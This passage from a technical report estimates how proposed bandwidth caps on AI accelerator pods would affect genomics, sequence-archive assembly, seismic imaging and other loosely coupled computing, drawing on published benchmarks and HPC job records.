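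On ordinary processors, a GATK pipeline took about 17 hours for a genome at 30-fold coverage and 60 hours at 100-fold. Parabricks, NVIDIA's GPU version of the same tools, was 10 to 78 times as fast, depending on the hardware. The slowest GPU set-up tested had two V100s, and the fastest probably had four A100s. If these set-ups produced the two ends of the range, a genome at 30-fold coverage takes about 1.7 hours on the V100s and 13 minutes on the A100s.

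Samarakoon and colleagues tested Parabricks on ten samples, six with high coverage and four with low. On four A100s, each sample took between about 10 and 75 minutes. Dividing their published Google Cloud costs for the whole set by the hourly prices gives the total running times. Four L4s, a cheaper GPU, took about 21 hours ($83.42 at $4.01 an hour), and eight H100s took about nine hours ($448.01 at $48.77 an hour). The H100 machine was only 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as the L4 machine, and the total cost was more than five times as high.

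The disks may explain this poor return. The GPUs repeatedly fell idle during alignment, when Parabricks does most of its reading and writing. Samarakoon and colleagues think the GPUs were waiting for data, but they couldn't confirm it because Parabricks is closed-source. If they are right, GPUs in some pipelines already process data faster than it arrives, even without a cap.

GPUs help less with DeepVariant. *Accelerated long-read variant calling with Clair3 for whole-genome sequencing* reports that DeepVariant took 93 minutes with a GPU and 128 minutes without one at 30-fold coverage. The data came from a different kind of sequencer, which reads thousands of letters at a time. Clair3, a rival program, took 23 minutes on a machine with a consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090. These times cover variant calling alone.

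### Traffic per accelerator-day

At 17 hours per genome, a server processes 1.4 genomes and reads 71 GB of raw data per day. That would just fit within Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB/s per node, or 86 GB per day, but it would trigger their alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour.

The GPU figures in the table assume 50 GB for a genome at 30-fold coverage. For Samarakoon and colleagues' samples, they also assume that the six large ones have about 50-fold coverage, so those six together would hold as much data as ten genomes at 30-fold.

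| Set-up | GPU-hours per genome at 30-fold coverage | Input per accelerator-day | Compared with Scher and Thiergart's 84 MB | Compared with Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 43 GB | Compared with Lucid Computing's 150 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s, Marangoni and colleagues | 0.9 | 1.4 TB | 16,000 times | 32 times | 9 times |
| Four A100s, Samarakoon and colleagues, longest run | 3.0 | 400 GB | 4,800 times | 9 times | 2.7 times |
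| Two V100s, Marangoni and colleagues | 3.4 | 350 GB | 4,200 times | 8 times | 2.4 times |
| Eight H100s, Samarakoon and colleagues, from the bill | 7.3 | 160 GB | 1,900 times | 3.8 times | 1.1 times |
| Four L4s, Samarakoon and colleagues, from the bill | 8.3 | 140 GB | 1,700 times | 3.3 times | 96% |

Four of the five set-ups exceed even the loosest allowance. If every GPU in one of Lucid's racks analysed genomes and all the raw files came in over the link, the work would take about one to nine times as long as without the cap, even with transfer and computing overlapped. The last two rows come close to fitting because those machines used their GPUs inefficiently. The bills may also cover setup time or more than one variant caller, which would make the traffic look lower than it is.

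Faster software, like faster chips, makes the cap more restrictive. A newer version of Parabricks cut Marangoni and colleagues' run time by 30 percent. *X-BQSR* (2026) describes a GPU program for correcting quality scores that is several times faster than the equivalent part of Parabricks. On its largest dataset, 898 million reads, it applied the corrections in 205 seconds, against 743 for Parabricks. If the reads were 150 letters long, that file would be about 72 GB, and the program would have read it at roughly 350 MB/s. Lucid's cap allows a whole rack 125 MB/s. A laboratory that kept its aligned files outside the pod and fetched them again for each step would make its traffic problem several times worse.

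Stronger compression would help. The reads cover the same genome 30 times, so a program that exploits the overlaps can store the letters in far less than two bits each. If it shrank the raw file to 15 GB, the V100s would need about 106 GB a day, within Lucid's allowance, but the faster A100 set-up would still need 2.8 times the allowance. Finding the overlaps also takes computing outside the pod, and some of it repeats the work of alignment.

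### Combining many genomes

Studies of large groups add joint genotyping, which analyzes each position in all the samples together. Weak evidence for a variant in one person becomes more convincing if other people clearly have it. Joint genotyping also distinguishes a person who matches the reference from one whose reads didn't cover the position well enough to tell. For this step, HaplotypeCaller writes a longer file for each sample, called a GVCF, which records the strength of the evidence even where it finds no variant. *CannSeek?*, a database of genetic variation in cannabis plants, used the standard method of merging these files in a shared database and then genotyping all the plants together.

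This is the only step that makes samples depend on each other, but the work can still be divided by position. One machine can process a stretch of chromosome 1 for every person in the study while another processes the next stretch. The pipeline has to regroup the data from one file per person into one file per stretch.

If 100 pods have each analysed 100 people, and each GVCF is 3 GB, which is a rough guess, then each pod holds 300 GB. Each pod then handles one percent of the genome, so it sends nearly all of its data to the others and receives about as much from them. The exchange would take 40 minutes at Lucid's limit, three and a half days at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, and four weeks at Scher and Thiergart's.

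Loading the raw reads for the same 100 people moves 5 TB into each pod, which takes 11 hours at Lucid's limit. The independent part of the work therefore moves about 17 times as much data into the pod as the part that combines the samples. A rule that exempted independent tasks and restricted communicating ones would exempt the work that puts more load on the network.

### Assembling a public archive in 30 hours

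The Sequence Read Archive is a public collection of raw sequencing data from all kinds of organisms. At the end of 2023, it held about 50 petabases, or 50 million billion letters. Chikhi, Lemane and colleagues (*Logan*, 2025) assembled nearly all of it by joining overlapping reads into longer sequences, which are much smaller in total and easier to search than the raw reads.

They divided the work into 27.3 million datasets and ran it on tens of thousands of machines in Amazon's cloud. For each dataset, a separate copy of the program downloaded the reads, discarded the quality scores, assembled the sequences and uploaded the results. The copies sent progress reports to a database but did not need to communicate with each other. The work took about 30 hours, peaked at 2.18 million processor cores and used around 30 million core-hours. At an assumed price of one to four cents per core-hour,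 that would cost between $300,000 and $1.2 million.

Chikhi and colleagues say they compressed the original data more than a hundredfold, and the more compact of their two sets of results takes up 0.31 PB, so the original files must have been at least 31 PB. Reading them in 30 hours required an average of about 290 GB/s, or 25 GB per core-day. That rate is higher than the 260 GB/s that CERN reported for worldwide transfers on its computing grid. The team got this bandwidth by running the machines in the same Amazon data centre as a copy of the archive.

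All this ran on ordinary processors. The same work would run poorly on capped GPUs. If one GPU replaced ten cores, it would need 250 GB a day, well over Lucid's allowance.

Serratus, an earlier system that *Bioinformatics Goes Viral* credits to Edgar and colleagues (2022), searches the archive by comparing raw reads with known sequences. *Metatranscriptomic analysis uncovers prevalent viral ORFs compatible with mitochondrial translation* describes a virus search that ran Serratus with 300 machines for downloading, 500 for alignment and 20 for merging the results. The search completed 981 of 1,000 datasets. More than a third of the machines downloaded data, and the alignment machines were a type that Amazon sells for its fast network connection.

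Later searches need far less data when they use Chikhi and colleagues' assembled sequences. Searching all of them takes about 11 hours on 60,000 cores, with traffic of 11 GB per core-day. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, but traffic per core-day fell only by about half because the search also needs far less computing.

The searches found more than 200 million relatives of enzymes known to break down plastic. The team made 161 of them in yeast, and 35 worked. After a second round of tests, the two most active enzymes produced four times as much of one of the plastic's building blocks as a leading engineered enzyme did. A search of human samples found that a common herpesvirus had become active in immune cells grown to treat cancer, including samples from 5 of 16 donors in one set. Nobody had reported this in that type of therapy before.

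### A sequencing centre under a cap

How much a cap would affect a sequencing centre depends on both how many genomes it produces and how fast it can analyse them. Marangoni and colleagues' sequencer, an Illumina NovaSeq 6000, can produce 44 to 50 genomes in about 44 hours, or roughly 25 genomes (1.25 TB of raw data) a day. At the analysis speeds they measured, one to four GPUs could keep up.

A centre with a CPU cluster would be unaffected if the cap covered only AI chips. At 17 hours per genome, it would need 18 servers for each sequencer. However, *Rapid NGS Analysis on Google Cloud Platform* found that Sentieon, a commercial program that runs on CPUs, took 3 to 3.8 hours per genome, while Parabricks took 4.1 to 4.7 hours on the GPU machine in the same test. At Sentieon's speed, four servers would be enough. Many centres could therefore give up GPUs and lose little except the price of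 a licence.

A centre that does use capped GPUs is best off keeping the sequencer and its storage on the same side of the link as the GPUs, so that the raw reads never cross it. Results for 25 genomes, at about 300 MB each, come to 7.5 GB a day, which fits even within the 10.8 GB that Scher and Thiergart would let a whole pod send. Backing up the aligned reads elsewhere would add 1.25 TB a day, too much for either of the two tighter caps. Some laboratories already keep the whole analysis on site. *Decentralizing Clinical Tumor Exome Analysis* describes one that aligns reads and calls variants on two benchtop NVIDIA workstations, though this laboratory sequences only the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, so its files are much smaller.

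However, most sequencers are not in the data centres that house most AI chips. A sequencing centre that rents capped GPUs therefore has to send its raw data through the link, and disks in the pod only smooth the flow. The 4 TB of fast storage that Lucid Computing allots each rack would hold 80 genomes. One sequencer would take about three days to produce that much data, but a rack would analyse it in one to four hours if all 72 GPUs worked at the speeds Marangoni and colleagues measured.

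Lucid's bandwidth cap by itself would still be loose enough for most centres. Under the cap, one rack could receive up to 216 genomes a day, the output of eight sequencers, and would need 8 to 31 of its GPUs to analyse them. The other GPUs could do work that moves less data. The cap would slow only an operation large enough to use every GPU in its racks for genomes, which would take 20 to 80 sequencers per rack.

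Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB/s cap, a two-GPU node could receive fewer than two genomes a day. The centre would need 15 nodes for each sequencer, using 30 GPUs for work that one to four could do. Their hourly alarm would raise the requirement to 26 nodes per sequencer. Exempting incoming data would avoid most of this extra hardware, because the results are so small.

Scher and Thiergart's slow connection would take more than four and a half days to deliver a single genome to a pod of 128 GPUs. The fast connection they suggest opening every 48 hours could deliver two days of a sequencer's output in under a minute. That schedule would be fine for a research study, but a hospital diagnosing a critically ill newborn might have to wait two days before the analysis could start. The hospital would do better to run that genome on ordinary processors, even though that would take 17 hours.

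## Seismic imaging: independent shots joined by a sum

Oil and gas companies map rock layers deep underground by recording echoes. Computers can process the echoes from each sound source separately, just as they can process each genome separately, but they then have to add the results together. The most demanding method repeats this whole cycle many times. Seismic imaging is a more direct test of interconnect caps than film rendering or genomics, because oil companies buy the same data-centre GPUs as AI companies.

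### The survey

In a marine seismic survey, a ship releases a burst of compressed air. The sound travels into the seabed, and part of it reflects wherever the rock changes. Receivers towed behind the ship or resting on the seabed record the echoes for about ten seconds. The ship then moves on and fires again. Each firing is called a shot, and a three-dimensional survey has around 100,000 shots, according to Witte, Modzelewski and colleagues (2019) in *An Event-Driven Approach to Serverless Seismic Imaging in the Cloud*.

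*Is 3D frequency-domain FWI of full-azimuth/long-offset OBN data feasible?* (Operto, Amestoy and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger survey, over the Gorgon gas field off north-western Australia, with 697,345 shots and 3,100 recorders on the seabed. Swapping a source and a recorder leaves the recording unchanged, so a computer can treat each recorder as the source and simulate 3,100 shots instead of nearly 700,000.

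Ten seconds of sound, sampled every 4 milliseconds, is 2,500 numbers, or 10 KB. Each Gorgon recorder would therefore hold about 7 GB if it recorded every shot, and the whole survey would total 22 TB. The ship fired over an area of 980 square kilometres, so that is 22 GB per square kilometre. The Stanford Exploration Project's *High-Performance Computing & Seismic Imaging* gives a typical range of 10 to 100 GB per square kilometre.

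### Reverse time migration

Reverse time migration turns the recordings into a picture of the rock layers. It starts from a rough model of the ground, a three-dimensional grid with the speed of sound, c, at every point. In its simplest form, the wave equation describes how the pressure p changes:

∂²p/∂t² = c²∇²p

The term ∇²p measures how the pressure at a point differs from the pressure around it. To simulate a wave, the program moves forward in small time steps Δt, updating every point from its neighbours:

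p(next) = 2p(now) − p(previous) + (cΔt)²∇²p(now)

For each shot, the program first simulates the source's wave spreading through the ground. It then feeds the recorded echoes in at the receivers' positions in reverse order, last sound first, so that they travel back down to where they came from. An echo leaves a rock boundary at the moment the source's wave arrives there. The program therefore multiplies the two waves at every point and moment, and adds up the products:

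image(x) = Σ(shots) Σ(t) S(x,t) × R(x,t)

S is the source's wave and R is the wave of returning echoes. Their products build up at boundaries and mostly cancel elsewhere. The sum over shots is the only connection between them.

Within a shot, the two waves run in opposite directions in time, so the program needs the early moments of S at the end. For a grid of a billion points, saving S every 10 milliseconds would take 4 TB. According to Oil Review Middle East's *DUG expands data-centre capacity with major NVIDIA H200 deployment*, DUG, an Australian seismic company, has machines with eight GPUs and 32 TB of flash storage. That is just enough for one such shot per GPU. Lucid Computing would give a whole rack of 72 GPUs only 4 TB.

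A program that lacks the space can store S at a few moments and recompute the rest. In a two-dimensional test by Witte and colleagues, this cut memory use from 62 GB to 5 GB but raised the running time from 5 minutes to 45. Running S backward alongside the echoes takes less computation, adding only one more simulation, but it works poorly where the rock absorbs much of the sound.

### Full-waveform inversion

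Migration gives a blurred picture if the model of the ground is wrong. Full-waveform inversion corrects the model, m, by simulating what the receivers should have recorded and comparing it with what they did record:

misfit(m) = ½ Σ(shots) ‖simulated(m) − recorded‖²

The program sends the differences backward through the ground, much as migration does with the echoes, and correlates them with the source's wave. Each shot yields a gradient g, with one number per grid point that indicates how changing the speed of sound there would affect the misfit. The simplest correction adds up the gradients and takes a step of size α:

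new m = m − α Σ(shots) g

*Joint elastic full waveform inversion of multi-component geophone and distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. A coordinator sends the model to all the workers, each worker returns a gradient and a misfit for its shots, and the coordinator adds them up and updates the model. Every shot in the next round needs the updated model, so all the machines must wait for the slowest shot and the sum.

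The rounds start with low frequencies, because a simulated wave that is more than half a cycle off can be matched to the wrong peak in the recording. Operto and colleagues worked up from 1.7 to 13 cycles per second (Hz) on part of the Gorgon data. Many inversions also use only some of the shots in each round. *The upper mantle of Europe and Western Asia* (2026), which used earthquakes instead of air guns, cut the computation per round about tenfold this way and still needed about 400,000 GPU-hours.

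### What crosses the link

A block of ground 40 km long, 25 km wide and 8 km deep would cover the same area as the Gorgon survey. A grid with 20-metre spacing would have a billion points, the upper end of what Witte and colleagues describe as realistic, and one image or gradient would take up 4 GB.

*Automated MPI-X code generation for scalable finite-difference solvers* (Bisbas, Luporini and colleagues, 2023) reports how fast GPUs simulate waves. Its figures imply that one A100 updates about 8.6 billion grid points per second in a model where sound travels at different speeds in different directions. At that rate, a simulation of 5,000 time steps would take just under ten minutes, and a shot that needs three simulations would take about half an hour. All 3,100 shots would take about 65 GPU-days.

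A migration that loads the 22 TB of recordings once would therefore move about 340 GB per accelerator-day. That is 2.2 times Lucid's allowance, 8 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, and 4,000 times Scher and Thiergart's. A grid with 20-metre spacing can't represent waves much above 20 Hz, so sampling the recordings every 10 milliseconds would be enough. That would cut the traffic to about 130 GB per accelerator-day, just inside Lucid's allowance. The images add little traffic, because each pod can sum its own and send out a single 4 GB image.

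Production work can require much more data. In *DUG Sets Foundation For Exascale HPC Utility With Xeon Phi*, Morgan (2019) reports that Phil Schwan, DUG's chief technology officer, said a machine running a standard migration reads 10 to 30 MB/s. That is 0.9 to 2.6 TB a day, or 6 to 17 times what Lucid would allow a GPU. Each of DUG's machines had a single Xeon Phi, a processor about a tenth as fast as an H100. Schwan didn't specify the type of migration, and some types do far less computing per byte than reverse time migration.

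Keeping the recordings inside the pods changes the result. Suppose a company runs full-waveform inversion on 1,152 GPUs, with the same grid and half an hour per shot. Each GPU processes two or three shots, so a round takes 90 minutes of computing. Each pod then adds up its gradients, sends the 4 GB sum to a server outside the cap, and waits for a new 4 GB model. The computing can't overlap with these transfers, because the next round needs the new model.

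| Cap | Pods needed | Time to load the recordings once | Traffic per accelerator-day in later rounds, each way | Exchange time per round | Slowdown in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 9 of 128 GPUs | 222 days | 500 MB | 18 hours | 13 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 576 of 2 GPUs | 10 hours | 32 GB | 2.2 hours | 2.5 |
| Lucid Computing | 16 of 72 GPUs | 3 hours | 890 MB | 64 seconds | 1.01 |

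Small pods do badly because every pod has to send a full gradient, whether it contains 2 GPUs or 128. If we ignore Lucid's ban on anything but model requests and consider only its bandwidth cap, the inversion would run at almost full speed after a three-hour start. Scher and Thiergart's fast connection could load each pod's share of the recordings in under a minute, but it opens only every 48 hours, and the inversion needs an exchange after every 90 minutes of computing.

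With a third as many shots, each round would move the same amount of data after only 30 minutes of computing, so the slowdowns would rise to about 37, 5.4 and 1.04.

The server that adds up the gradients needs a fast link too. If it sat inside one of the two-GPU nodes, the other 575 nodes would have to send it 2.3 TB through a 1 MB/s connection, which would take almost four weeks per round.

Witte and colleagues note that this calculation closely resembles training a neural network. Its traffic also resembles that of DiLoCo training, with long quiet periods between bursts as large as the model. The seismic bursts are smaller, at 4 GB compared with about 810 GB for Llama 3.1 405B before compression, but they would still trigger Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. Of the loosely coupled workloads considered so far, full-waveform inversion would be the hardest for a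 traffic monitor to distinguish from secret training.

### Running shots on separate cloud machines

Witte and colleagues have run seismic imaging on rented machines that could not communicate with each other. Their first system ran on Amazon's cloud, and they tested it on a two-dimensional model with 1,348 shots. Each machine fetched one shot's recordings from shared storage, computed a gradient, wrote it back and shut down. As gradients arrived, small programs started automatically and added them together, up to ten at a time, so the sum was ready within seconds of the last shot finishing. The researchers completed 30 rounds of 80 shots each.

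The main overhead was starting the machines, which took several minutes in every round. But a permanent cluster would have wasted more money. For 100 shots on 100 machines, they calculated that the faster machines would have spent a total of 248 minutes waiting for the slowest, on top of 397 minutes of computing.

The second test was three-dimensional and ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Witte, Louboutin and colleagues (2019, *Serverless seismic imaging in the cloud*) used reverse time migration to make 1,500 images of a block 10 km square and 3.3 km deep, with a grid of 171 million points. Each image took two hours on average. The run cost $10,750 and would take about 30 hours on 100 machines. Those totals are consistent with one machine per image, although, according to the paper, each image used two to get enough memory. Two machines per image would have cost about $21,600.

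Each image takes up 685 MB, so a machine that finishes 12 a day sends out about 8 GB. It takes in more than that, because every image needed 638,401 recordings. At 10 KB each, those would come to 6.4 GB per image, or 77 GB a day. That would fit within Lucid's allowance for one GPU, but these machines used ordinary processors, and a GPU ten times as fast would need 770 GB a day.

These tests are good evidence that shots don't need to communicate with each other. They are weaker evidence about caps, because Amazon's machines had 10 to 100 Gb/s links to storage, at least ten times what Lucid would allow a whole rack.

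### When one shot outgrows a chip

Geophysicists want higher frequencies because shorter waves show finer detail. Doubling the frequency halves the grid spacing in all three dimensions, which takes eight times the memory. It also doubles the number of time steps, so the total computing rises sixteenfold. Schwan told Morgan that going from about 10 Hz to as much as 100 Hz takes 5,000 to 10,000 times the computing.

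Raising the frequency makes the traffic between shots less of a problem. At double the frequency, a gradient is eight times as large but takes sixteen times as much work to compute, so its traffic per accelerator-day halves. Recordings need only twice as many samples, so the traffic from loading them falls to an eighth. The difficulty is then within each shot, which may no longer fit on one GPU.

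How soon that happens depends on the physics. Bisbas and colleagues list the number of values that four wave models store at each point, and at four bytes per value a billion points need:

| Wave model | Values per point | Memory for a billion points |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, same speed in all directions | 5 | 20 GB |
| Sound, speed varies with direction | 12 | 48 GB |
| Elastic, which adds sideways (shear) waves | 22 | 88 GB |
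| Elastic with absorption | 36 | 144 GB |

The first two fit on an 80 GB GPU. For anything larger, the program splits the grid into blocks, one per GPU, and the GPUs exchange the blocks' edges at every time step, as in a weather forecast. Bisbas and colleagues took grids that just fit on one A100, split them across 128, and got 25 to 42 percent of the ideal speedup. Efficiency started to fall beyond four GPUs, where the exchanges had to travel between servers over InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers. Larger grids lose less efficiency, because a bigger block has more interior points for each point on its edge.

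In *Communication Strategy Selection for Multi-GPU 3D FDTD*, Obieke (2026) tested giving each GPU a thicker edge from its neighbours so that it could run several steps before the next exchange. The gains were modest, partly because the GPUs have to compute the overlapping parts twice. They would be even smaller under an interconnect cap, because sending an edge eight times as thick one-eighth as often moves the same number of bytes. A thinner edge would help more. *Nodal Discontinuous Galerkin Simulations for Reverse-Time Migration on GPU Clusters* (Modave, St-Cyr and colleagues, 2015) uses a different method of solving the wave equation, which has a thinner edge.

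Most shots should still fit in a large pod. Lucid's 72-GPU rack has 13.5 TB of memory, enough for about 150 billion points of the elastic model, and 128 H100s could hold about 115 billion. Either would let a company image the Gorgon-sized block at about five times the frequency of the billion-point grid, or nearly 100 Hz, although slow shear waves need a finer grid and saving the source's wave takes extra space. Schwan says DUG's large inversions run in groups of "a few dozen nodes" that communicate closely, while the groups work quite independently of each other. One group could probably fit in a pod of either size. A two-GPU node with 160 GB could barely go beyond the billion-point grid.

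A shot slightly too big for Lucid's rack would be impractical. Splitting it between two racks across its smallest face would require sending about 2.1 GB each way at every time step, assuming an edge four points thick and nine values per point. At 125 MB/s, that takes 17 seconds. Computing the step would take about a fifth of a second at A100 speeds, so the shot would run around 80 times slower.

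Operto and colleagues used a method that also couples the shots. It solves one large set of equations for each frequency instead of stepping through time, and it reuses most of that work for every shot. At 13 Hz the equations took up 8.3 TB across 128 machines. The machines needed 37 minutes for the shared part, then four more to compute the waves for all 650 recorders. Such a job would fit in the memory of either large pod, and little data would have to enter. A recording at a single frequency is one complex number, so the input for all 650 recorders and 400,258 shots is about 2 GB. This is among the most tightly coupled seismic methods, yet it would put far less load on a pod's outside link than migrating the independent shots.

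### Why oil companies buy fast networks

In May 2026, TotalEnergies (2026) announced a contract for Pangea 5, a supercomputer costing more than 100 million euros, with NVIDIA GPUs and an InfiniBand network. It should enter service in 2027, and its first listed purpose is seismic imaging. The company doesn't explain why it chose a fast network, but there are several likely reasons.

Pangea 5 will also support AI research, and TotalEnergies planned to use its predecessor to simulate oil reservoirs, carbon storage and the wind around wind farms. Simulations of flowing fluids are usually tightly coupled. Seismic jobs also need bandwidth to read recordings from shared storage, and the largest shots have to be spread over several servers.

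Old software is another reason. According to Witte and colleagues, seismic programs typically use a message-passing library even to hand out independent shots, so they are written for a stable cluster. Luiz Monnerat of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, told a conference that moving its seismic programs to the cloud would be complex and might take several years, according to HPCwire's *Inside Petrobras Resurgent Investment in HPC* (2023). He also said an offshore well can cost up to $50 million. A better network is cheap by comparison if it produces a better image in time for a drilling decision.

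Petrobras used more than 80 percent of its computing capacity for seismic processing, Monnerat said, and at least 80 percent of its capacity came from GPUs. Its newest large machine, Harpia, cost 435 million reais and has a peak speed of about 146 petaFLOPS, according to Petrobras. Harpia uses H100s and runs reverse time migration up to 1.8 times as fast as its A100-based predecessor, according to *Modernizing Geophysical HPC at Petrobras* (Balancin, Vilela and colleagues, 2025). At 67 trillion operations per second each, about 2,200 H100s would reach Harpia's peak speed.

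DUG, by contrast, bought 82 machines with eight H200s each, the same class of chip that AI companies use, and gave each machine a 100 Gb/s network connection. The eight-GPU server that Cisco describes has 3,200 Gb/s. DUG evidently expects its GPUs to do useful seismic work with a thirty-second of the usual bandwidth, helped by the large flash drives in each machine. But Lucid would allow far less, only 1 Gb/s for a rack of 72 GPUs.

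## How much computing is loosely coupled: evidence from job records

Sparing loosely coupled work makes a cap less disruptive only if there is a lot of such work. Companies such as DUG and Petrobras publish little about how they divide up their machines, but many public computing centres release records of the jobs they run. A typical record shows when a job started and ended and how many nodes it held. It doesn't show what the program was doing or, usually, how much data it moved.

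A job's size is the best available substitute for a direct measure of coupling. One-node jobs are a rough stand-in for loosely coupled work because they have no other nodes to exchange data with, although they still read and write files. The machine time a job used is measured in node-hours, its number of nodes multiplied by its running time in hours.

### Shares at different kinds of centre

Perlmutter is a supercomputer at NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre. Its GPU section has 1,792 nodes with four A100s each. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers the jobs that ran there in March 2025, excluding staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that barely used the GPUs. Of the remaining 75,703 jobs, 64,183 (85 percent) ran on one node.

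Large jobs took a disproportionate share of the machine. The paper doesn't give their node-hours, but its other figures allow an estimate for one-node jobs. These ran for about 55 minutes on average, so together they used about 59,000 node-hours, or about 4 percent of the 1.33 million the machine could supply in a month.

One-node jobs must account for a somewhat larger share of the node-hours in use, because some nodes were idle or ran jobs that the researchers left out. The 11,520 larger jobs lasted about two hours on average, so they would have had to average 55 nodes each to fill the rest of the machine. If they averaged only ten, one-node jobs made up 20 percent of the recorded node-hours. The true figure is probably closer to 4 percent, since *A Case For Intra-rack Resource Disaggregation in HPC* (Michelogiannakis, Klenk and colleagues, 2022) reports that NERSC keeps well over 99 percent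 of its nodes assigned to jobs.

XSEDE, a program that gave American researchers time on supercomputers, has longer records. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) covers its jobs from July 2011 to September 2017. Machine time is measured in service units, which are core-hours adjusted for the speed of each machine. One-node jobs used 5 percent of these units in late 2011 and 21 percent in the first nine months of 2017. They made up more than 60 percent of all jobs in that later period.

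Those figures leave out the Open Science Grid, which ran the program's high-throughput jobs, but including it would change little. From 2015 on, high-throughput jobs outnumbered supercomputer jobs almost ten to one, but the supercomputer jobs used about 100 times as many units in total. The average supercomputer job therefore used about a thousand times as many units as the average high-throughput job.

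The proportions reverse at centres built for independent tasks. Cochard and Simon published records of 44.7 million jobs from 2024 at the French IN2P3 centre, which serves particle physicists and astrophysicists. The centre divides its machines into partitions. The main high-throughput partition, which confines every job to a single machine, received 99.5 percent of the jobs and 96.6 percent of the allocated processor time. Only one partition, with 16 machines, lets a job use several machines at once.

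Some GPU clusters also run mostly small jobs. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, examined ten days of job records from autumn 2024 for a Princeton University cluster with 319 A100 GPUs. Researchers from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs, and chemists and chemical engineers used about 61 percent of the GPU time. Ninety-five percent of the jobs asked for a single GPU, and these took 74 percent of the GPU time. Only seven jobs used more than one node.

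One-node jobs used the smallest share of GPU time on a cluster that develops language models. SAKURAONE, a Japanese cluster with 100 nodes of eight H100s each, was used from December 2024 to March 2025 to adapt two models of about 70 billion parameters to medical text. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta report in *SAKURAONE* (2026) that 76.9 percent of the cluster's jobs ran on one node but used only 1.8 percent of the GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3 percent of the total and used 73.3 percent of the GPU time.

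| Records | Period | Small jobs counted | Share of jobs | Share of machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURAONE | December 2024 to March 2025 | One node (8 GPUs) | 77% | 1.8% |
| Perlmutter | March 2025 | One node (4 GPUs) | 85% | 4% to 20% (estimate) |
| XSEDE | January to September 2017 | One node | Over 60% | 21% |
| Princeton cluster | Ten days in autumn 2024 | One GPU | 95% | 74% |
| IN2P3 | 2024 | High-throughput partition | 99.5% | 96.6% |

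### Job counts and machine time

Small jobs are the majority in every row of the table, but their share of machine time ranges from almost nothing to almost everything. Counting jobs gives a one-hour run on one node the same weight as a week-long run on 50 nodes. Suppose a centre runs 90 jobs that each use one node for an hour, and ten jobs that each use 50 nodes for ten hours. The small jobs are 90 percent of the jobs but use 90 of the 5,090 node-hours, less than 2 percent.

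A job's duration can matter as much as its number of nodes. Jobs longer than a day used 70 percent of the GPU-hours on TX-Gaia, an MIT cluster with 448 V100s, between March and September 2021, according to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026). Long jobs also tend to work better under an interconnect cap if they load their input once and then work on it for days.

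Job counts also depend on how people package their work. The epidemiologist could submit the sweep of 10,000 one-hour simulations as 10,000 jobs or as 417 day-long jobs, and the amount of computing would be the same. At IN2P3, one user submitted 28 percent of the year's jobs. That user's group submitted 36 percent of all jobs that year but used 19 percent of the processor time.

The cost of a cap is mainly the computing capacity it takes away, and machine time measures that. If workload i makes up a share wᵢ of the machine time and runs sᵢ times slower under the cap, then

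share of capacity lost = Σ wᵢ(1 − 1/sᵢ)

A workload that runs at half speed loses half its capacity, and one that becomes impractical loses all of it. If one-node jobs were unaffected and all larger jobs became impractical, XSEDE's machines would have lost 79 percent of their useful capacity in 2017, and Perlmutter would lose 80 to 96 percent. A centre could avoid this loss by capping only part of its machine and running the one-node jobs there. The share it could cap without displacing any work is roughly the share of machine time that small jobs use.

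Job counts are more useful for estimating how many experiments or people a cap would disrupt. One laboratory may learn as much from hundreds of small jobs as another does from one enormous simulation.

Machine time can overstate how much computing a job does, because a job can hold GPUs without using them. One-node jobs on SAKURAONE spent 69 percent of their time with the GPUs less than 20 percent busy. Konishi and colleagues explain that many of these jobs prepared data or evaluated models, work that depends more on ordinary processors and storage. On Perlmutter, 12 percent of the one-node jobs never used three of their four GPUs. A cap that slows such jobs wastes less computing than one would estimate from their GPU-hours, and some of the jobs could move to machines without GPUs.

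### Measured traffic on Cori

Michelogiannakis and colleagues measured network traffic across the whole of Cori, an earlier NERSC supercomputer, by reading its network counters every second for two weeks in April 2021. Most job records lack such a measurement. Cori had no GPUs; 2,388 of its nodes had Intel's Haswell processors and 9,688 had Knights Landing processors, which have more but slower cores.

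Three quarters of the time, a Haswell node used at most 0.5 percent of its network capacity and a Knights Landing node at most 1.25 percent. A later paper, Michelogiannakis, Arafa and colleagues (2023), *Efficient Intra-Rack Resource Disaggregation for HPC Using Co-Packaged DWDM Photonics*, gives the higher figure for Cori as a whole. Each node could send and receive 16 GB/s, so the percentages convert as follows:

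| Traffic in each direction | Haswell nodes | Knights Landing nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the time, at most | 0.01%, or 1.6 MB/s | 0.08%, or 13 MB/s |
| Three quarters of the time, at most | 0.5%, or 80 MB/s | 1.25%, or 200 MB/s |
| Average | 0.74%, or 118 MB/s | 0.95%, or 152 MB/s |
| Highest one-second reading | Almost 100%, or 16 GB/s | Almost 100%, or 16 GB/s |

These percentages are small only because a supercomputer's links are so fast. Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s for a whole rack of 72 GPUs is 0.8 percent of what a single Cori node could send, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap of 1 MB/s is 0.006 percent. A node that used 200 MB/s would use 200 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap, 115 times one GPU's share of Lucid's, and about 200,000 times one GPU's share of Scher and Thiergart's. Even the typical Haswell reading of 1.6 MB/s is above Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap and only just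 within one GPU's share of Lucid's.

The comparison overstates the problem in one way, because Cori's counters include data passed between nodes working on the same job, and a large pod would keep much of that inside. They also include every file nodes read from or wrote to shared storage, and that traffic would usually cross a pod's edge.

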